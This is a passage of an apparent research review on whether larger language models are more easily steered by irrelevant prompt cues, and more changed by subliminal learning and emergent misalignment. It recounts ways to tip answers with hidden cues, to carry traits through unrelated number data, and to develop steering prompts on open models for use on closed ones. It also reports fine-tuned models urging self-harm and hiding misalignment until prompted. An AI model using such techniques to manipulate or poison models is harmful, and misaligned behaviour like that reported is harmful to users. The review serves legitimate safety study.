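In the real experiments, the gap between the highest and lowest prompts was about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. That ratio is a poor measure of how suggestible a model is. If L slots each move the log-odds up or down by a, the standard deviation among random prompts is a√L and the full range is 2aL, so the ratio is 2√L for any a. This gives 6.3 for ten slots and 8.9 for twenty, and having more than two options per slot raises it. We would therefore expect a ratio of roughly ten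 from any model in which the effects of cues add together. The range in log-odds is a better measure for comparing models of different sizes.

### Are these cues associations?

Some of the animal lists do seem to affect answers through familiar associations. Qwen2.5-32B's answers almost always approved of causing the smaller harm after a list that included a wasp, a rat, a viper and a vulture, but almost never after one that included a snow leopard, a guinea pig and a red panda. Answers from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, described the model as conscious after a list with a chimpanzee, an orca and a dolphin, but not after one with a python, a cobra and a hornet. These are only examples, but they fit common ideas about which animals are menacing and which are intelligent.

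Other cues may not work through association. When the model was asked whether it preferred 5 or 7, much of the effect of the technical settings came from a single field, such as a priority level of 5. The model may just have repeated a recent digit from the prompt, much as the larger models in Kukreja and colleagues' experiment repeated "calculator". It is also hard to see what concept a model would associate with a missing full stop or a misspelt "trees".

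Transfer between models gives some further support to this distinction. Boix-Adsera and Tessler gave the extreme prompts they had found for one model to the other 15. Most pairs of models moved in the same direction, especially within a family. The animal cues transferred significantly better than chance, as did some paraphrases and technical settings. If models learn similar associations from similar text, we would expect animal cues to transfer better than typing errors. Transfer also means someone could develop a prompt on an open model and use it on a closed one.

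Rewording the rest of the prompt may not do much to reduce the effect of irrelevant cues. In two models, fifteen rewordings of the text around a list of animals changed the starting log-odds a lot but hardly changed each animal's relative effect.

### Model hypnosis by size

The experiment included five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion. The table shows one published example for each of seven of these models. Each probability is for the answer "yes", or for 5 when the choice was between 5 and 7.

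| Model | Cue | Question | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Paraphrases | 5 or 7 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Typing errors | 5 or 7 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Technical settings | Conscious | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Animals | Moral question | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | Paraphrases | Moral question | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | Typing errors | Moral question | 0.00 | 0.97 |
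| Qwen3-14B | Technical settings | 5 or 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

These examples can't show a trend with size, because no two rows within a family have the same cue and the same question, and the researchers chose the examples because the answer flipped. Rounding also hides most of the effect, since 0.00 could mean 0.4 per cent or 0.00002 per cent, a difference of about 10 in log-odds. The examples do show that models from 3 to 32 billion parameters can be susceptible to irrelevant cues. Boix-Adsera and Tessler don't claim a trend, and they list the effect of scale among their open questions.

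Their method could answer the question fairly easily. For each cue and question, one could plot the standard deviation of the log-odds across the same 12,000 random prompts against the number of parameters. This would avoid having to search for extreme prompts, since such a search might work better in some models than in others. Separate plots for animals and typing errors would help show whether any trend came from associations or from a general sensitivity to wording.

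### Reasoning models and near-certain answers

Reasoning before answering doesn't prevent model hypnosis. Over 100 fresh answers to each prompt, changing only the list of animals took Claude Sonnet 5 from never saying it was conscious to always saying so. Another pair of lists took Gemini 3 Flash from choosing 5 in 1 per cent of answers to 99 per cent. Typing errors had a smaller effect on GPT-5.6-terra, raising its "yes" answers to the moral question from 31 to 87 per cent.

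We can't use these figures to rank the models, partly because the cues and questions differed. Changes in probabilities that start close to 0 or 1 are also harder to detect in reasoning models. Researchers can read an ordinary model's log-odds directly, so they can detect a change from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, which varies from run to run, so they have to sample many answers and count them, and a hundred samples will usually miss a change that small.

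Boix-Adsera and Tessler therefore checked the starting probabilities first and concentrated on combinations where the closed models were undecided. This was a sensible way to test whether hypnosis is possible, but it can't show how common hypnosis is. It could also bias a comparison of model sizes. If larger models are certain more often, dropping near-certain answers will remove more of the cases in which larger models are hard to move.

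### Four studies that compared sizes

A single irrelevant detail in a prompt can affect what a model writes. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) called this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* and found it in 13 models. For example, if a prompt mentions that someone likes yellow, a model might make them a school bus driver.

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) looked for the same effect in Qwen2.5 models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Each model's score was the percentage of cases in which adding an irrelevant detail to the prompt brought the answer closer in meaning to that detail. A score of 50 per cent would mean no leakage, and every model scored higher. Leakage tended to increase with size, but the second-largest model usually had the highest score. These small models seemed more prone to leakage than the Llama and OpenAI models that Gonen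 and colleagues had tested, which suggests that differences between families can outweigh differences in size.

*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found the opposite trend for emotional wording. When a prompt contained an irrelevant expression of feeling, less of that feeling appeared in larger models' answers. The two results may be compatible. A favourite colour can suggest a job when the prompt gives no better basis for choosing one, while larger models may be better at identifying a sad remark as irrelevant to the task. Neither study tested this explanation.

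The third study, *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), gave models secret information and had them write stories, then asked other models to guess the secret from the text. Within the Llama family, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models leaked nothing detectable, and leakage increased with size. The paper suggests that larger models leak more because they keep track of their instructions better over a long text and can write a wider variety of stories. With more variety, a slight influence from the secret can decide between options that are otherwise about equally likely.

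This second explanation is close to the steering hypothesis, because it describes a weak association tipping a close choice. But capable models do not necessarily leak the secret. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed it from DeepSeek's stories 87 per cent of the time, but from a GPT model's stories only 43 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

In *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a theme carries over into later creative work. A model read either a vivid passage, for example about the sea, or a dry one about shipping containers. After two turns of neutral technical conversation, it had to invent something, such as a product name or a slogan. Another model then compared the results from the two passages and scored how much the theme had influenced the work.

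| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 44.1 (7B) | 44.3 (72B) |
| Qwen3 | 47.7 (8B) | 49.7 (32B) |
| Llama | 47.5 (3.1, 8B) | 42.7 (3.3, 70B) |

Susceptibility shows no consistent trend with size, even though the larger Qwen2.5 model has ten times as many parameters as the smaller one. The two Llama models differ in release as well as size. All 17 models in the study scored between 42 and 52, so the test may not separate models well enough to detect a modest effect of size, but it would probably have shown a large, general increase in susceptibility.

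### Number priming in three Claude models

*Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026) contains the clearest claim that capability makes models more susceptible. Every prompt asked for 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Before this request, some prompts showed an assistant answering "Think about a number" five times, with numbers that were random, lucky, linked with emergencies, or extremist codes such as 88 and 1488. Other prompts had nonsense words in place of numbers, or no examples. Abram ran each version 100 times on three Anthropic models and counted the villains, criminals and authoritarian figures among the guests.

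- Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, invited much the same mix of guests whatever the numbers were.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 invited more dark figures after every kind of example. After the extremist codes, a few of its lists consisted entirely of Nazi leaders.
- Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, also shifted towards dark figures, but two to four times less than Sonnet did, and without the all-Nazi lists.

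Abram calls the effect "capability-gated" and argues that Haiku was immune because it lacks the rich cultural associations the effect depends on. But the experiment didn't test for those associations, and a count of guests can't distinguish a weak association from a strong starting preference. Haiku could associate 1488 with neo-Nazism and still prefer guests like Einstein and Marie Curie so strongly that the numbers made no visible difference.

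The test also doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Anthropic hasn't published the three models' parameter counts, Haiku belongs to an earlier release than the other two, and their training may differ in many ways. Even if we assume that size increases from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, the effect rises and then falls. Abram suggests that Opus may recognise the numbers as irrelevant and mostly discount them, or that it may be just as affected as Sonnet but have better safeguards against extremist output. Repeating the test on open models, with and without safety training, could help distinguish between these explanations.

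Sonnet's results also mix at least two effects. Lucky numbers also made its guest lists darker, so some of the change must come from the examples' format or from the mismatch between the examples and the task. After the nonsense words, about 40 per cent of Sonnet's answers were more nonsense instead of a response about the dinner party. To isolate the effect of the extremist codes' meaning, the comparison should be with random numbers rather than with a prompt without examples.

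Even then, the codes may not be entirely irrelevant. In the prompt, the assistant itself answers 14, 88 and 1488 when asked to think of a number. A model that continues the text might reasonably infer that this assistant is an extremist and choose guests to match. A more capable model could be better at that inference without associating these numbers more strongly with Nazis.

### Entangled tokens

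With other numbers, it is much harder to see what a model could infer. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, told Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved owls and asked for its favourite animal. "Owl" was the most likely answer, and the most likely number, further down the list, was 087. When they instead told the model that it loved the number 087, the probability of "owl" rose from 1 per cent to a level that put it among the five most likely answers. The number 23 had a much larger effect on "cat", raising its probability from 1 to 90 per cent, a shift of 6.8 in log-odds.

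They call this subliminal prompting, and it worked for 12 of the 18 animals. They developed it to help explain subliminal learning.

Their explanation is token entanglement. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its internal state has only a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. When two overlap, raising one token's score also raises the other's. On this account, "owl" and "087" are linked because their output vectors happen to overlap, not because people associate them.

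The limited number of dimensions doesn't by itself explain large effects. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even randomly chosen vectors are nearly at right angles, so many tokens can be represented with little interference. A strong overlap would have to come from how training arranged the vectors. The Qwen experiment showed a behavioural association that works in both directions, but didn't establish that the output vectors cause it.

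Llama-3.1-70B has twice as many dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B and the same vocabulary, so its tokens are less crowded. If crowding were the whole explanation, larger models should be less susceptible to irrelevant cues.

### What changes between Llama 8B and 70B

Velmurugan's comparison of these two models fits that prediction in one respect. For 14 of the 18 animals, the similarity between output vectors predicted behaviour less well in the larger model. The behavioural link did not clearly differ between the models (the 95 per cent interval for the difference in correlation was −0.056 to 0.009).

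The result that might seem to show greater susceptibility comes from copying the internal state from one number prompt (the donor) into another (the recipient). Velmurugan used a regression to see which prompt the animal's score then followed:

score after copying = α + β·(donor's usual score) + γ·(recipient's usual score)

If β is 1 and γ is 0, the copied state has full control. The table gives β for states copied at five depths.

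| Depth in the model | 25% | 50% | 75% | About 90% | About 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.592 | 0.780 | 0.974 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.007 | 0.773 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.984 |

The copied state gains control earlier in the larger model, relative to its total number of layers. Averaged over depth, β is 0.254 in the smaller model and 0.540 in the larger one, and it is higher in the larger model for all 18 animals. It is also higher when both models have eight layers left to run (0.948 against 0.592).

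But β measures only the share of a score difference that copying the state reproduces, not the size of the difference. Suppose the donor's number gives "owl" a score 0.1 points higher than the recipient's number does in one model, and 5 points higher in another. If copying the state reproduces the full difference in each, both models have a β of 1, even though the second is 50 times as sensitive to the number. By the last layers, β is close to 1 in both Llama models, so the main difference between them is the layer at which the state at the final position comes to determine the answer.

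The behavioural correlation has a similar limitation, because it would stay the same if every number moved the larger model's animal scores twice as far. A direct measure of susceptibility would be how much each animal's log-odds vary across the 1,110 number prompts in each model.

The link may also depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. Llama stores a number such as 087 as one token, but the two small Qwen3 models that Velmurugan tested split numbers into several. When Velmurugan scored the whole sequence of digits, the positive correlation disappeared (−0.050 and −0.048). Averaging the score per token made the correlation look positive again, but only because one-, two- and three-digit numbers differed as groups. Researchers comparing models with different tokenizers could easily mistake an effect of tokenization for an effect of size.

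### Stated opinions and direct instructions

A user's opinion is a more ordinary kind of cue. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared its effect with that of a direct instruction, using 160 prompts on ten topics from abortion to gravity. In the implicit prompts, the user stated a belief and asked a yes-or-no question about it. The explicit prompts also told the model to focus on evidence for or against the belief. Every prompt had an opposite version, so a model that ignored the cue would agree with it half the time.

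| Model | Answer followed the instruction | Answer agreed with the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% |

Instructions had a large effect on most models, while opinions had a small effect or none. Only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the user significantly more than half the time. (The paper's discussion names Claude instead of Qwen, which doesn't match its results.) These two results are a little less certain than they look, because the tests treat ten repetitions of each prompt as independent. Changing the reasoning setting from medium to high made no systematic difference in the three models that allowed it.

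The study can't show an effect of size, since the three open models all have 70 to 72 billion parameters and the developers of the other models haven't published their sizes. But it does show that a model that follows instructions more often isn't always more affected by opinions, since Gemini followed instructions most often and was among the models least affected by opinions. Larger models may well be better at following instructions, but that alone gives little reason to expect them to respond more to implicit cues.

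Implicit cues could still be harmful even if one opinion has a small effect. Reversing the user's opinion changed Qwen's answers by about 13 percentage points on average. For a question that starts near 50 per cent, that is a shift of about 0.5 in log-odds, close to the value of a single cue in the ten-cue example. Adas and colleagues tested only one opinion at a time, so their results don't rule out a much larger effect from several cues that point the same way.

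## Does training on narrow or unrelated data change larger models more?

Fine-tuning on harmful examples has changed some very large models more than small ones, but the evidence for a steady trend with size is weak. That evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one way makes it behave badly in others. Hardly any studies test whether size affects subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it.

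### How one bad habit spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that contained only code with security holes. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity.

Associations may explain why narrow training changes unrelated behaviour. If a model associates hiding flaws in someone's code with malice, training it to hide flaws may also strengthen other behaviour it associates with malice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports a version of this explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens internal features that represent a misaligned persona.

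The harmful behavior may stay closer to the training data than that. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal states. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

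That figure comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, though the pattern held across many layers. Open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the advice data, and they leave more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness could therefore explain part of the correlation for the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code.

Li and colleagues also found that changing the format of the training examples, but not their content, cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. In one model, the internal directions for misalignment learned from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), while those learned from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04).

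These results are evidence against a single link between all bad behaviours. They fit a narrower account, in which the effects of training spread to prompts that the model already represents as similar to the training prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Neither study tested whether such links are stronger in larger models.

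### The correlation with size

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide the strongest evidence that size matters. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, they also fine-tuned a second copy of each model on secure code as a control. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

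Each copy then completed each of 240 sentences three times. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment was the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

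| Open model | Parameters | Gap in two runs | Runs with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06, 4.42 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34, 2.29 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02, 1.21 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11, 0.35 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99, 2.06 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33, −0.37 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34, 1.00 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46, −0.48 | 0 |

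The other four open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, had gaps between −0.28 and 0.29. GPT-4o's gap was 2.38. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67 (p = 0.012). Only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a clear effect in both runs.

The correlation depends heavily on the four largest models, which are GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and the two versions of DeepSeek. For the nine smaller ones, the published gaps and the logarithm of size give a correlation of only about 0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.8. (The same calculation for all 13 gives 0.75, a little above the published figure.)

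The model sizes are also open to question. The figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is an outside estimate. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (about 37 billion and 22 billion, respectively). Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters. If they had counted only the active ones, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models would have been the largest open models in the study, and neither showed a clear effect in both runs.

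Models of equal size gave very different results. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average gap of 3.74, about twice that of its base version. Both runs of GPT-OSS-20B showed an effect in the opposite direction, though neither was clearly different from zero. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a couple of very large models, or differences between model families, could explain the correlation.

They repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, and the correlation rose to 0.90. All 12 open models became misaligned, including the smallest. But the test questions are about harm and human safety, so a model that had only learned to give reckless advice would also score badly. The correlation may be higher partly because larger models learned more of the reckless behavior in the examples.

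### Comparisons among smaller models

Below 200 billion parameters, the results conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Dickson's 2025 experiments on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters found *less* misalignment in larger models, though the correlation (magnitude 0.63) was not significant (p = 0.07). They also report that Chua and colleagues found more misalignment in the larger of two Qwen3 models. After fine-tuning on medical data, Qwen3-32B was misaligned in about 42 per cent of answers and Qwen3-8B in at most 9 per cent. Fine-tuning on insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B, so whether there is any effect depends on the training data.

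A broader comparison found no clear relationship with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to toxic language. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, the score was

score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

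If fine-tuning raises a model's rate of bad behaviour from 20 to 40 per cent, the model scores 0.25, because the rate rose by 20 points out of a possible 80. The table gives the average scores for the two model families with more than one size, and for the two models that changed most.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
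| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |

The differences within model families are small compared with those between them. The Qwen3 comparison is also imperfect, because the scores exclude incoherent answers and fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers by 26.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 12.9 in the larger one. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per dataset. They tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, so a threshold above 200 billion remains possible.

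One model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, with a score of 0.001. It has an unusual design, and LoRA left many of the components that combine information across tokens unchanged, which Domingues and colleagues suggest could explain the result. If so, a model can look resistant because the training method doesn't modify the relevant parts of it.

The study also shows that a standard test can miss a change in a linked trait. Models fine-tuned on insecure code showed no misalignment on the eight questions that most researchers have used since the original experiment, but their average score for discrimination on the larger test was 0.18. Models fine-tuned on misaligned answers to maths problems also showed no misalignment on the eight questions, but scored 0.31 for deception on the larger test.

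### Stronger links or faster learning?

Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model for about 40 steps, saving copies along the way. For each run that ended in misalignment, they took the latest copy that was not clearly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. By that point, the model had made on average 93 per cent of its eventual progress at writing insecure code. Stopping there would have avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of that progress in five of the seven runs, and 75 and 87 per cent in the other two.

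This suggests another explanation for the trend with size. If a larger model goes through the same stages in fewer steps, a test after 40 steps could find it misaligned when a smaller model isn't yet. The last safe copy came at step 8 in both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 and at steps 24 and 12 for Qwen3-235B, compared with step 28 for the 70-billion-parameter model and step 32 for the 30-billion-parameter model. However, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base stayed safe the longest, until step 36, so size doesn't fully explain the order.

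The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, also differed between models, and it can greatly affect how misaligned a model becomes. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 per cent of the default, misalignment fell by 76.5 per cent, while the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the coding task.

A fairer comparison would train the smaller models for longer and test all the models at the same level of coding skill. The 93 per cent figure doesn't allow that comparison, because it measures each model against its own final skill. If larger models were still more misaligned at equal skill, the habit would be spreading further in them, and faster learning could not be the whole explanation.

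The delay before misalignment is hard to explain with the simplest account based on associations. If learning to write insecure code directly changed linked traits, they should change together from the start. Truthfulness came closer to this pattern. Coding progress had a mean correlation of 0.62 with damage to scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, compared with 0.07 for the main alignment test. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviours closer in meaning to the training task change sooner. Writing unsafe code without telling the user is a form of deception, so we would expect truthfulness to decline early if the habit spread through associations.

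Early stopping may also hide a change instead of preventing it. When system prompts called for malicious, evil or insecure behaviour, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 per cent for the fully trained copy and 21 to 27 per cent for the secure copy. The model had apparently become easier to push towards misalignment before its ordinary answers showed it. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the early-stopped copy's rate under the evil prompt (45 per cent) was closer to the secure copy's (36 per cent) than to the fully trained copy's (74 per cent).

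### A trait hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is stranger because the training data doesn't show the trait that the model picks up. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher model can pass on a preference for owls to a student model trained on lists of numbers it generated. Code and step-by-step reasoning could transmit traits too. A student became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's solutions to maths problems, although the researchers had kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning.

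The effect usually depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues conclude that the data contains patterns specific to a model rather than hints that any model could pick up.

They also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount δ. On any training input, their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error and a learning rate η, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and δ is

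δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, even though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. The argument needs both models to start from the same weights. It also says nothing about how much the preference for owls will change, so it doesn't predict a stronger effect in larger models.

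### What carries the trait?

According to *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), Schrodi and colleagues attribute the signal to a small number of tokens. At most points in a list of numbers, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write the same digit. At a few points, called divergence tokens, several continuations are about equally likely, and the teacher's preference determines which one it writes. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* supports this account with a different trait, a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice tests. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving the divergence tokens out of training reduced the transfer to a quarter of its original level, and what remained could be noise. Schrodi and colleagues also found that the effect persists without the entangled tokens that link owls with numbers in prompts.

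Divergence tokens explain where the signal is, but not why learning it makes a student model prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. Removing this vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer.

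Blank and colleagues also tested 16 animals and found that students learned to prefer those whose vectors could steer the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. Four animals had vectors with no steering effect, and the preference did not transfer for any of them. Blank and colleagues suggest that the model represents these traits too weakly. This is close to the third claim of the steering hypothesis, that stronger associations make a model easier to steer, although they compared traits within a model and not models of different sizes.

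Other results limit this account. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found that traits with effective steering vectors transferred better in a small Pythia model, but the relationship was no longer detectable after controlling for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) compared teachers given a prompt with teachers given a steering vector. Students of the steered teachers learned something like the vector, but students of the prompted teachers did not, even though their preferences sometimes changed at least as much.

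The training method also matters. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is the rank and α sets the size of the change. A low rank allows the weights to change in only a few directions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at a middling rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and vanished when they trained all the weights. It was also fragile. One student chose wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test used the same system prompt as its training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, against 8.9 per cent before training.

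Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the peak came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on about 25,800 lists of numbers, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. Full training could also transmit the preference, but needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full training in Pythia-160M, and Morgulis and Hewitt found it with steered teachers, so the effect is not just an artefact of LoRA.

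Feng and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the weights favours simple changes, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to imitate its numbers. A rank-8 change covers a smaller share of the possible directions in a larger model because the weight matrices are bigger. Researchers who use the same rank and learning rate for every model may therefore mistake an effect of those settings for an effect of size.

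### Accidental links and meaningful ones

Subliminal learning seems to involve two kinds of link. One of them, between an animal and the numbers, appears largely accidental. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise strengthened transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. It should have weakened transfer if transfer depended on learned associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives.

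However, the traits a student acquires do depend on meaning. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) checked 30 possible answers after each student's training, not only the teacher's favourite. Training on data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Across five models and several kinds of training data, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait in 75 per cent of cases, and an answer from the same group, such as another colour of similar hue, did so in 56 per cent. This is good evidence that training a model towards one concept also strengthens concepts that the model links with it.

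Zhao and Zhong then tested what predicts this spread in Qwen2.5-7B. One measure combined the numbers a teacher favoured with how strongly those numbers promoted an answer when used in prompts. Its correlation with transfer ranged from −0.04 to 0.29 across 12 settings. Steering the model with the vector from the teacher's prompt predicted transfer much better, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81. The links found with number prompts are therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn, at least in this model, which weakens any argument that infers the effects of training directly from number prompts.

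### Which models are susceptible?

Models of similar size differ enormously. The table shows results for students of prompted teachers, with animal preferences and lists of numbers.

| Student | Transfer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Strong for several animals | van der Weijden and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-4B | Weaker | van der Weijden and colleagues |
| Ministral-8B | Almost none | van der Weijden and colleagues |
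| Llama-3.1-8B | None | Nief and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Close to 100 per cent | Hadley and Gultepe |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-mini, DeepSeek-7B | Ineffective | Morgulis and Hewitt |

The first three rows come from *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), which also tested preferences for politicians. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, against 0.06 per cent for a control. But training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals.

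The two results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much transfer depends on the setup. Hadley and Gultepe searched for good training settings and used 30,000 lists for each animal, while Nief and colleagues used 10,000. The data can contain a signal even when transfer fails. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) recovered the teacher's preference from data that barely changed Llama students. Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer in all four of their models by steering the teacher instead of prompting it.

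Training on unrelated data can change larger models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters became better at counting letters after training on unrelated text from a copy that had been trained to count them. Its accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points in the best setup, to 59.8 per cent. The text had no effect on a model from another family. There was no smaller Qwen model for comparison, so the result shows that the effect exists at that size, but not whether it grows with size.

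Tang and colleagues, who worked mainly with Pythia models, come closest to comparing sizes within one family. Contrary to the original findings, they detected some transfer between models with different starting weights, including models of different sizes, but it was much less reliable. Students had a stronger preference than every control in 97 per cent of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and in 18 per cent when one had 160 million parameters and the other 410 million.

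In another experiment, student models wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that a teacher model gave to each next token. Pythia-160M passed on a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them when the roles were swapped. Swapping the roles changes both the student and the teacher, so the result could equally mean that larger students learn such preferences more readily or that larger teachers transmit them less well.

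Tang and colleagues separated the teacher's role from the student's by varying each one's stage of pretraining, with size fixed at 160 million parameters. When they fine-tuned students from different stages on numbers from the same teacher, later students generally acquired more of its preference. Numbers from later teachers also generally had more effect on the same student. When teacher and student came from the same stage, transfer stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply. A model can therefore become more susceptible without gaining parameters, so a difference between a small and a large model could come from how far each was pretrained.

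Researchers could isolate the effect of size by using each Pythia model as both teacher and student, with teachers whose preferences are equally strong. They would need to tune the learning rate for each size and compare changes in log-odds. If they also measured how well the teacher's vector steers each model before training, they could check whether any increase in transfer goes with a stronger representation of the trait or only with faster learning of the numbers.

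## Is this a vulnerability that grows with capability?

Some vulnerabilities grow with model size, but capability doesn't reliably make a model easier to exploit. In several experiments, it was easier to plant a harmful behaviour in a larger model through its training data, but in others size made no difference or made it harder. More capable models are, if anything, slightly less likely to obey instructions hidden in the text they read. The results for training data may have little to do with associations, since larger models learn even meaningless patterns from fewer examples.

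### The argument and its weak points

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More capable models pick up more of the regularities in their training data.
2. An outsider can use those regularities as cues to steer a model.
3. Post-training hides the associations without removing them.
4. Models therefore become more exposed as they become more capable.

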